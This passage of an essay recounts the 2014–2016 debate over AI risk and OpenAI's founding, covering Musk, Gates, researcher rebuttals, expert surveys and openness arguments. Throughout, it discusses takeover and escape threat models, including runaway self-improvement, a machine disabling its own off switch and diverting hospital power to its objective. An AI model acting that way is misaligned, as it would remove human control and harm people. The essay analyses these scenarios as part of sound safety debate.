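Musk's description is only half right as history. With fission, people managed containment before the explosion. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and the first bomb went off two and a half years later, after an enormous effort. Fusion fits Musk's description much better. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and in 2015 nobody had yet built a fusion power station.

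Musk could have used the same physics to explain a runaway. In a chain reaction, each split atom causes on average *k* more to split, so after *n* rounds the size of the reaction has been multiplied by *k* to the power *n*. With *k* at 1.01, a thousand rounds multiply it by about 21,000, and with *k* at 0.99 it almost dies out. Recursive self-improvement similarly depends on whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one. At Boao, Musk did not explain where the machine's energy comes from, but Gates did. If the jump takes a week, the containment has to be ready before anyone switches the machine on, so the two accounts fit together well, though neither man connected them.

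Musk concluded from the comparison that people should put "vastly more effort into AI safety than we should into advancing AI". The world was nowhere near doing this in 2015. Musk's gift to AI safety research totaled $10 million, while press reports put the price Google had paid for DeepMind alone at $400 million or more.

Gates also seems to have accepted that this caution would cause delay. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015) quotes him as not opposed to developing AI but wanting people to be particularly careful, and as saying "it may take more time to develop AI". The rest of the quotation is in such strange English that its exact wording is not very reliable, but he probably meant that if safety makes AI arrive later, it should arrive later. Gates told the audience his view of the risk was no different from Musk's. In January he had said he was not among those who wanted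 to slow things down.

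## How AI researchers answered, 2014 to 2015

On 19 November 2014, Musk had dinner at the Palo Alto home of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who had also invited two other executives and two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory. The researchers tried to talk Musk out of his view that AI was dangerous, but he didn't change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told the group, as Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory and was at the dinner, recalled in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

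Other researchers also argued in public, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who disagreed with Gates. Not all of them opposed safety research. LeCun, for example, signed the open letter of January 2015. Some objections also applied more to one man than to the other, because an argument against Gates's example of a learning algorithm may not apply to Musk's example of a spam filter.

### Further off than a mouse

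In January 2015 Popular Science ran several researchers' answers under the headline "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Most of them argued that superintelligence was far off. The article said that even a machine as intelligent as a mouse was a long way off. *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, also in Popular Science, reported that LeCun thought human-level AI was so difficult, and possibly hopeless, a goal that superintelligence was moot for the foreseeable future.

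The magazine also asked Vicarious, one of the two AI companies Musk had backed, what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, and concluded that it was doing nothing. This casts doubt on Musk's claim, in his deleted Edge comment, that the leading companies had "taken great steps to ensure safety". He may have meant DeepMind. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, its co-founder Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale to Google.

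The *Popular Science* writer added an argument of his own, that general intelligence would not "suddenly, miraculously" solve itself, because AI programs do not breed and compete until a lucky mutation sets off runaway improvement. AI programs indeed do not evolve this way, but neither Musk nor Gates had said that they did. The machines Good described design their successors deliberately, and Gates assumed that a person would write the learning algorithm.

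The mouse is a better objection, at least to Gates. If researchers have to build an artificial mouse, then a dog, then a chimpanzee, they will get years of warning, and his jump will become a series of smaller steps. But Gates could use the same example to defend his view. A mouse's cortex looks much like a human one with about a thousandth as many neurons. If both run the same general learning algorithm, a company that matched a mouse on one computer might match a person on a thousand, and many companies own that many. Nobody knew whether his assumptions were right, but if they were, the jump would come right after the mouse.

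Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought any danger from superintelligence was centuries away. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay Robohub reprinted in 2014, he told everybody to relax. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might produce AI with the intentions of a lizard. He compared the problem with flight, where people had built winged machines for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as birds do. Faster computers helped, but engineers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling.

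This is a good argument against people who expect intelligence to appear once computers are fast enough, but Gates was not one of them. In his account, computers were already fast enough, and no one had yet found the idea that would make them intelligent.

Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and forecasters in every decade tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which counts equally against Musk's "10 years at most" and against "centuries".

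Stuart Russell made a similar point in a comment on Edge.org, using the history of physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell wrote that the gap between an expert's denial and the breakthrough can be hours, rather than the centuries that Brooks suggested. This one well-chosen example shows that an expert's confidence may be a poor guide, but it doesn't show that AI was near. Szilard needed another five and a half years to demonstrate the reaction in uranium.

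Even if superintelligence was far off, that did not show it would be safe when it arrived. Bostrom had said in his preface that he was not predicting an early breakthrough, and Gates spoke of decades. Of the three, only Musk had given a date that the researchers could call absurd.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, criticised the reasoning behind such dates in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the essay that prompted both Russell's comment and Musk's deleted one. He argued that people who know they are accelerating cannot conclude that they will arrive soon unless they also know how far away the place is and what lies in between. Musk's comment, which described progress as "close to exponential" and gave a five-year timeframe, made this mistake. Four days after Lanier's essay appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded, replied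 to the debate in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI did not think that AI progress was exponential, and its case for worrying did not depend on that. Lanier was therefore right about Musk's forecast, but the theory behind Musk's fears did not depend on the forecast.

### Tools without aims

Brooks's second objection, reflected in his title, was that AI is a tool and tools have no aims. Deep learning can teach a machine to recognise cats, but it doesn't give the machine any "intent" or wants, and he thought a machine could not be malevolent without them.

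His example was the Roomba, which he thought might have more will of its own than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way round the furniture and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt in the air flow, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it cannot connect people with the dirt.

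A Roomba that could make this connection would be in much the same position as Musk's spam filter, which works out that people are the source of spam. Musk assumed from the start that his machine was superintelligent, so it already had all the understanding that the Roomba lacks. The remaining objection is that somebody would also have to give the machine an intention to do harm.

Russell denied this in the same Edge comment, which the Future of Humanity Institute quotes at length. He wrote that the main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He defined "quality" as the expected score on a utility function, presumably written by a human designer. If the objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the solution may be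 terrible.

For example, a machine might divide 100 units of electricity between filtering spam, which gets *x* units, and running hospitals, which get the rest. Its score is the share of spam it catches, *x*/(1 + *x*), and hospitals do not appear in that formula. With 99 units, the machine catches 99 per cent of spam and the hospitals have one unit left. Taking that unit raises the score to about 99.01 per cent. A person would leave it for the hospitals, but a system that maximises the score takes it, without any intent that Brooks would recognise.

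The result depends on *x* and *y* competing for the same supply. If the hospitals had their own generators, the machine would have no reason to take their power, and Russell allowed for such cases by writing "often". But he also made Bostrom's point that a capable system will try to acquire more resources whatever its task is, which makes such competition much more widespread. This point also repairs Musk's spam example more simply than an elaborate scoring rule would, because people would lose out to the machine's demand for electricity whether or not they sent spam.

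LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made a subtler version of the objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted Etzioni as saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can beat every human alive without trying to stop them from switching off the computer.

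Etzioni's distinction is right about chess programs, whose world consists of 64 squares. It is less comforting about a machine that acts in the same world as its off switch. Scientific American gave the example in 2016 of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Like the grass-counter, it has a strong incentive to disable its own switch, and it needs no separate urge for independence to do so. Still, the distinction means that people could choose to build very intelligent systems that only answer questions, which would be safer. Whether they would stop there depends on customers as much as on computers, because customers who want a task done will not be satisfied with advice about it.

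Lanier thought the argument about aims was a distraction. He imagined cheap, 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people. It makes no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent the drones, so he wanted society to deal with the "actuator", the part that does the physical damage, instead of worrying about the software. This is sensible for drones but works less well as an answer to Musk, because it requires people to know in advance which devices are dangerous. Russell observed that a capable system on the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure, which nobody is going to ban.

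Russell did not agree with Musk on everything. He wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he thought infeasible and misdirected. Musk had said at MIT a few weeks earlier that he was increasingly inclined towards some oversight. Russell wanted AI researchers to change their own goal, from intelligence alone to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this with fusion research, in which containment is part of the job. Musk made a similar nuclear comparison at Boao the following March.

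### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng was the chief scientist of Baidu, whose head sat between Musk and Gates at Boao. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In early 2015 he told a conference in San Francisco that the worst case was widespread unemployment, not killer robots, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Gates also expected problems with jobs to come first, but he and Ng differed about what would follow and when.

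In his best-known remark, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in a few hundred years, when people may have colonised the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but that he didn't know. This is the fullest version of the remark, from an interview that is preserved on Splinter and that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) had linked to by 27 February.

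In the interview, Ng claimed that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. Shorter versions leave out that argument. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, on the question-and-answer site Quora, he wrote, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" This is less careful and makes the worry sound silly.

Ng thought human-level AI was far off, for a reason that bears directly on Gates's view. Programs translating between English and Chinese had by then been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both languages, far more than any person could read in a lifetime. They were still much worse than human translators who had seen a tiny fraction of it. Ng inferred that the human learning algorithm must be very different from any in use.

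Gates could have used the same example, because the content and the computers existed but the algorithm was missing, just as he said at Boao. Ng's evidence doesn't show how long it would take to find the algorithm or what would happen when somebody found it. Lanier had noticed, however, that translation services needed fresh examples from millions of human translators every day, because news and slang keep changing. Software of that kind could not learn everything it needed by reading the internet for a week. Software that learned as people do might need far fewer examples, but nobody had such software.

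Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized Ng's comparison of AI safety to overpopulation on Mars in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is "unfriendly AI"). One pointed out that working on Martian overpopulation would be absurd until several other things had happened, so the example assumes that working on AI safety is absurd too. Another thought that Ng had not considered whether a problem might be worth working on even if the work was unproductive.

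A larger difficulty is that Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars works only for a slow takeoff, and the speed of takeoff was in dispute. A Martian colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2 per cent a year would take about 350 years to reach a million, and the colonists could see the problem coming. If the jump to superintelligence took a week, as on Gates's account, or AI rapidly improved itself, as Musk feared, there would be no time to begin the work once the problem became visible.

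People who wanted to start early replied that the preparation might take as long as the technology. If it takes 40 years to build a superintelligence and 30 to learn how to make one safe, somebody has to start within ten years, and nobody knew either number. Russell also disputed the claim that the work could not be productive. He thought that people would have to align even relatively unintelligent machines with human values if those machines operated around people. A household robot, for example, must not cook the cat, and engineers could already work on that problem.

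Ng was more dismissive than his colleagues. According to a summary in the comments on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he regarded predictions more than five years ahead as useless, while LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people thinking about its long-term safety. LeCun agreed with Musk that there would be important issues when human-level AI came near. He thought people should discuss them but not act yet, partly because he believed the public already overestimated the risk. This left him closer to Musk than the newspapers suggested, since Musk's $10 million paid mostly for papers and workshops, which are largely discussion.

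### Shortcuts and slow experiments

None of this touched Good's loop directly. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, did so at the start of 2015, when Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that nobody would set off an intelligence explosion by accident, as though AI were a kind of "Smartonium" that blows up when enough of it is in one place. A system would have to carry out four steps, over and over:

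1. Run experiments on the world.
2. Discover new simplifying structures that make hard problems easier.
3. Design new computers and algorithms that use those discoveries.
4. Give the new systems the autonomy and resources to do the same again.

The experiments matter because thought alone rarely produces much progress outside mathematics and parts of physics. Physicists had to build the Large Hadron Collider, and engineers have to test prototypes. The need for experiments is an objection to Musk's claim of "rapid" self-improvement, and we can see how much it weakens that claim.

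Suppose that designing a better machine takes six months of thinking and six months of testing, and that each machine thinks twice as fast as the one before. Without the tests, the rounds take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, so an unlimited number fit into a year. With the tests, they take 12 months, 9 months, 7.5 months and so on, never less than six, so eight rounds fit into five years. Slow experiments therefore prevent an explosion in the strict sense, in which speed becomes infinite at a definite date. But the eighth machine still thinks 256 times as fast as the original, and speed keeps doubling about every six months. That would leave more time to react than Gates's week, but it would not be much more reassuring.

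Dietterich's second step is more serious because it could stop the doubling. Most of the interesting problems in reasoning are, as far as anyone knows, of the exponential kind in Selman's grant proposal, where faster hardware hardly helps. Suppose a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, and a machine can run 2⁴⁰ steps, enough for 40 parts. A structural shortcut that cuts the number of steps to 2^(*n*/2) lets it handle 80. To reach 160, it needs another shortcut as good as the first, and so on for each further doubling. If shortcuts run out or become harder to find, what Bostrom calls recalcitrance rises, and the machine goes back to adding a few parts at a time.

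Dietterich himself replied that, although we might hope all the important shortcuts have already been found, few computer scientists would claim their research had reached its limits. He did not rule out an intelligence explosion. He thought the first three steps were harmless and potentially very beneficial, and that the danger lay in the fourth, which no system he knew of had taken.

He therefore proposed to control it there, by limiting the resources that a system can give to the things it designs. He thought this would be easy, since engineers limit resources every day when they test new devices. It surely is easy for an engineer who wants to do it, but the safeguard depends on every owner of such a system preferring a limited one, and an owner racing a competitor may not. He also considered regulating the third step, but thought the rules would be hard to enforce.

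Edward Moore Geist, a researcher at Stanford, complained more generally that the alarm exceeded the evidence. In a rebuttal of Bostrom and Musk, excerpted in Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the idea of machines so intelligent that they gain "demonic powers" was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Russell had taken the opposite view in his Edge comment, writing that nobody needs a proof of catastrophe, only a convincing argument. Geist's standard seems about right for deciding whether to believe that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Russell's for deciding whether to spend a few million dollars to find out. Geist did agree that it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously.

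### How many experts expected a fast takeoff

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out what the field as a whole thought, which a few magazine quotations can't show. They sent a questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, before Musk or Gates had issued his warnings, so the respondents were not answering either man. A short version of the paper appeared in 2014, and Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*.

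Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", avoiding the term "human-level AI". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing. They also estimated how likely it was that, once it existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years.

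| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years of it (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
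| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The figures on the right show that few experts shared the belief in a fast runaway. Bostrom's "fast" takeoff lasts minutes to days and Gates's jump might take a week, so a consistent respondent could not give either a higher probability than they gave for two years. The median for two years was 5 per cent among the most cited authors. Across all respondents the median was 10 per cent and the average was 19, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Over 30 years, the most cited authors were evenly divided, while the people at the general intelligence conferences were nearly certain.

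In the bottom row, 42 per cent of the responses came from people at the general intelligence conferences, who had attended because they believed in the project. The two conference groups together supplied 68 per cent, and everyone in them had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Someone who belonged to two groups counted twice. The row for the most cited authors is the best guide to mainstream opinion, but it covers only 29 people.

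People who thought the subject foolish may also have ignored the invitation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who did not reply expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 100 of 123 participants said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never exist. Their skepticism was similar to that of Brooks and Ng.

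The survey recorded what people expected in 2012 and 2013, and its median year for a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines, 2022, has passed. But it still allows a fair test of Ng's advice to wait, based on what experts believed at the time. The most cited authors gave medians of 2024 for a 10 per cent chance and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance. If safety research needed 20 years and started in 2015, it would finish in 2035. A straight line between those two medians gives a chance of about 27 per cent that human-level machines would arrive first. If the research started in 2030, the chance would be 50 per cent. The 20 years are made up, but any long programme gives a similar result.

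Müller and Bostrom also asked how human-level machines would affect humanity in the long run. The most cited authors were fairly optimistic, giving an average probability of 60 per cent to a good or extremely good outcome. Although they were the group most sceptical about a fast takeoff, they still gave an 8 per cent probability to an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome. Respondents from the general intelligence conferences gave it 24 per cent. Müller and Bostrom did not ask what would cause a catastrophe, so respondents who feared a runaway machine would have given the same answer as those who feared a war.

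## The founding of OpenAI, May 2015 to January 2016

At Boao in March 2015, Musk and Gates had talked about what a superintelligence might do, but not about who would own it. On the evening of 25 May, Sam Altman raised that question in an email to Musk. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a Californian firm that invests in startups. He had been wondering whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

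### A Manhattan Project

Altman suggested that YC start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the staff would earn what they might have earned at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". These messages became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's responses to it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order.

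Altman's comparison to the Manhattan Project fits better than he may have intended. The project's physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 American investigators had learned that the German project was nowhere near a bomb, but work at Los Alamos continued. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sound advice for a carmaker, but if the danger comes from haste, overestimating competitors increases it by making everyone hurry.

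Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The project would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building. The researchers' rewards would not depend on what they built, so they would have less reason to build something they shouldn't.

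Under the proposal, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Pierre Omidyar of eBay, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, and Bill Gates. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Nothing in the founding emails suggests that anyone asked Gates, and he was not among the funders, chairmen or advisers OpenAI announced in December.

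Altman wanted to distribute the technology, but he also wanted to develop it first, and whoever did so would have it alone for a while. Until others got it, five men from the technology industry would have decided what it was used for, which would also have been a monopoly, although a non-profit one. If the takeoff was fast, that period might have been the only one that mattered.

By 20 November Altman had a legal structure in mind. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anybody released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The founders were therefore discussing limits on openness three weeks before they announced OpenAI. Musk replied by email that the project sounded like a subsidiary of YC, and that paying people partly in YC stock muddied their incentives. He thought an ordinary company with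 "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better, and did not comment on the rule. OpenAI later published his email as evidence that he had questioned the non-profit from the start, which is true, though he gave the matter only a few sentences.

### The name, the staff and the billion dollars

The project was still called YC AI in November. Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, told Musk on 22 November that he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever were thinking about new names and wanted his input. Sutskever was a leading deep learning researcher whom Google was trying to keep. By 8 December Musk was drafting text about "OpenAI". He has since said he came up with the name. The emails are consistent with his claim but do not show who suggested it.

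Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and that they should announce a commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

Musk also helped with recruiting. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and that its people had been cornering recruits at a conference. Altman suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", offered to call anyone who was wavering, and wrote that this was his "absolute top priority". Sutskever gave his word the same day. The founding staff had each accepted $175,000, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised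 that by $100,000.

Musk paid much less than a billion dollars. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million, the figure in the trial reports. This is consistent with OpenAI (2024), which put his contribution at less than $45 million, with more than $90 million from other donors. On the trial figure, Musk gave 3.8 per cent of the headline sum and nearly four times what he had promised in January for safety research.

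It is hard to say whether Musk broke his public promise, because it was vague. OpenAI announced that its funders had "committed" the money and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. His private promise was more specific. If he had to cover whatever the other funders did not, his share of the billion dollars came to about $900 million, but nobody seems to have asked him for close to that amount. In February 2016 Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to an index of trial exhibits in The Tech Emails Files. Musk's $38 million is a little under two thirds of that request.

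### The announcement

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Yoshua Bengio was among the advisers.

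The founders wrote little about danger. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers two of the dangers in this report, a badly built machine like Musk's spam filter and an obedient machine used by a tyrant. The announcement did not mention superintelligence, self-improvement or takeoff.

The best-known sentence in OpenAI's announcement, about who should have AI, went through several versions. The version on OpenAI's website differs by two words from the one in the press release that the Future of Life Institute published the same day. That press release survives in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015).

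| Version | What it has on distribution |
|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December | AI's power should be "not overly concentrated" |
| Altman's revision, an hour later | AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" |
| Press release, in Conn's copy | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| OpenAI's website | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |

Both drafts include the fear that a few people will hold the power. The published versions keep only the remedy, which is to distribute the technology broadly. Of the four texts, only the press release includes the possibility that distribution might be unsafe. The shorter wording was in circulation within a week, as a critic quoted it on 17 December. It makes a much stronger promise, because a company that distributes its technology as broadly as possible has no obvious reason to stop.

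In his draft, Musk had also looked forward to a future "desired by the sum of humanity". It is unclear how anyone would work out what humanity as a whole desires. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?* (2015) quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin asking who would get to define the good outcome. Lin added that things can still go wrong without the profit motive.

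### Many AIs or one

The founders explained their reasons more fully to Steven Levy, who had asked Gates about AI in January. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces the central exchange. Musk told Levy that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another favoured a small number. "We think probably many is good," he said, adding that it was also good if each AI could be an extension of somebody's will.

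Altman wanted AI to be available to everyone, not to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected that OpenAI's software would eventually surpass human intelligence, but that everyone would be able to use it instead of "just Google".

Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit, and left Altman to answer it. Altman said that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he thought many AIs would contain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if Dr. Evil gets it or it "goes off the rails".

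Taken together with Altman's email of May, the argument is that the safest course is to build superintelligence quickly and share it widely. It assumes that someone will build it and that, judging by current progress, it will be Google. Whoever had it alone would have no one to fear, so it is safer for many people to have it and keep one another in check.

This danger differs from the one in the spam filter example, where the machine kills people although its owner doesn't want it to. A monopolist's machine works as intended, and the danger comes from the person instructing it. Musk had not made this argument in his earlier warnings.

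A person can fear both a monopoly on superintelligence and a machine that nobody controls. A machine might obey its owner until it reached a certain level of ability and then stop, so people would face a tyrant first and an uncontrolled machine later. But nobody can rule the world with a machine he cannot control, so anyone who fears a monopoly assumes that somebody has already solved the problem that the spam filter illustrates.

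The remedies conflict more than the beliefs do. Suppose that anyone who has the technology runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of producing a machine that escapes. With one owner, the annual risk to the world is 0.01 per cent. With 10,000 independent owners it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Spreading AI among more owners makes a dictator less likely but an accident more likely. Someone who fears both has to decide which is the greater danger before choosing whether to spread the technology or guard it. Musk told Levy that having many AIs was "probably" good.

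Altman had a partial answer, since he meant the many AIs to guard against machines that go wrong as well as against villains. If one machine acquires a harmful objective, the others can act together to stop it. This works if the machines fail independently, but giving everyone the same design makes that less likely. Suppose five teams each design a machine separately, and each machine has a 10 per cent chance of having a harmful objective. The chance that a majority are harmful is then about 0.9 per cent. If all five teams instead download the same free program, with the same objective inside it, the machines share its faults and the chance is 10 per cent.

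Balance also depends on the speed of the takeoff. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles every 18 months, the leader's machine is about 1.26 times as capable as the next one, and any two rivals could restrain it. If capability doubles every week, six months is 26 doublings, and the leader's machine is 67 million times as capable. That machine would be the single all-powerful entity Altman wanted to avoid, even though everybody had started from the same published research.

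### The least careful builder

The main objection, Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, appeared six days after the launch. Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had read Bostrom and pointed out that Musk and several of the other founders evidently had too. The Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given his $10 million, republished the essay. Its copy (Alexander, 2015) keeps an earlier wording, in which Alexander says that AI will probably go from below human level to far above it very quickly. On his blog, he only asks what would follow if it did.

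He begins with a parable. In 1920 some worried, wealthy people realise that one country might corner the world's uranium and rule everyone else with atomic bombs. Their physicists discover a bomb that anyone can make without uranium, using parts of a Model T engine, though a small mistake in assembly will blow up the hemisphere. They are delighted to have prevented a monopoly and post instructions to every household in the world.

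Alexander thought that Levy and the founders were wrong to focus on Dr. Evil. He argued that if Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence at all, that would be a better outcome than anyone should expect. He thought the race that mattered was between Dr. Good, who will test his machine for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish. Because Dr. Amoral saves time by skipping the tests, Dr. Good can win only with a head start.

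A researcher who publishes a discovery loses his head start. Suppose that Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence in year 10, then takes a year to build it and three years to test it, so he is ready in year 14. Dr. Amoral, working alone, makes the same discovery in year 15 and switches his machine on in year 16, when Dr. Good's has been running for two years. If Dr. Good instead puts his discovery on the internet in year 10, Dr. Amoral can switch his machine on in year 11.

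Alexander assumes that the takeoff might be fast, and his main evidence is evolution. He writes that it took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, and only some tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The second figure does not really help him, because people's brains hardly changed over that period. Their knowledge grew because they could talk, write and copy one another. His evidence therefore suggests that accumulated knowledge matters enormously, which supports Gates's argument about reading the internet better than it supports a sudden leap in raw intelligence.

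His argument about monopolies is stronger. A government that notices a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself will probably act, as the American government threatened to do with Microsoft. An owner can therefore overpower a government only if his AI improves too quickly for anyone to respond. In such a fast takeoff, everybody else's AIs have no time to catch up and restore the balance, so openness cannot prevent a monopoly when it is most dangerous.

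| | Makers can control the machine | Makers cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Many similar AIs exist and no owner dominates: openness helps | Faults appear while the machines are still weak: openness spreads the faults, and lets more people look for them |
| Fast takeoff | The first owner wins: openness may help Dr. Evil to be first | The first machine wins: openness helps Dr. Amoral to be first |

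Alexander discusses three of these cases but unfortunately leaves out the slow takeoff with machines that are hard to control, where outsiders who can inspect the software might do the most good.

The parable is also a little misleading. Every household could get a Model T, but Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer, and publishing a method does not give him one. If the machine takes an enormous amount of hardware, the danger depends on the least careful of the few builders who can afford it, not the least careful in the world. Alexander is also too relaxed about the alternative when he asks whether Larry Page would really be a worse ruler than some of the existing ones. A company that could never be removed from power would be a disaster too, even if a smaller one than extinction.

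*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* responds to him by arguing that a fast takeoff is unlikely, because a machine gains knowledge by interacting with the world, which takes time. This resembles Dietterich's point about slow experiments. The paper adds that these interactions, along with the machine's demand for resources, would make an early human-level system hard to hide, so governments under public pressure could find secret projects and stop them. That depends on governments acting promptly against something they may want for themselves.

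A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, adds an objection that does not depend on the takeoff. It argues that DeepMind had been well ahead and had put some resources into safety, and that a credible competitor gave it a reason to hurry and would have done so even if OpenAI had never published anything.

### "Yup"

Alexander's essay reached Musk on 2 January 2016, at the bottom of an email congratulating him on landing a rocket. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem, that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and that he would like to hear the counter-arguments. OpenAI hid the sender's name in the copy it published, but the version in Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis". This was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the competitor OpenAI was founded to catch, so he had an interest in discouraging OpenAI, though that does not make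 his argument wrong.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes, and Sutskever answered less than an hour later. He wrote that the article was about a "hard takeoff". If one occurred, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he said, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. His summary is fair, and it corrects the parable by including the hardware, which the parable left out.

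Sutskever did not dispute any of it. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

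Musk replied five minutes later: "Yup".

The two sides have since disputed the meaning of Musk's one-word reply. OpenAI quoted the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require it to give away its most advanced systems. The quotation in the body of that post leaves out the bracketed text, which gave recruitment as a reason for openness. Still, Musk had been clearly told that OpenAI would become more secretive, and he agreed.

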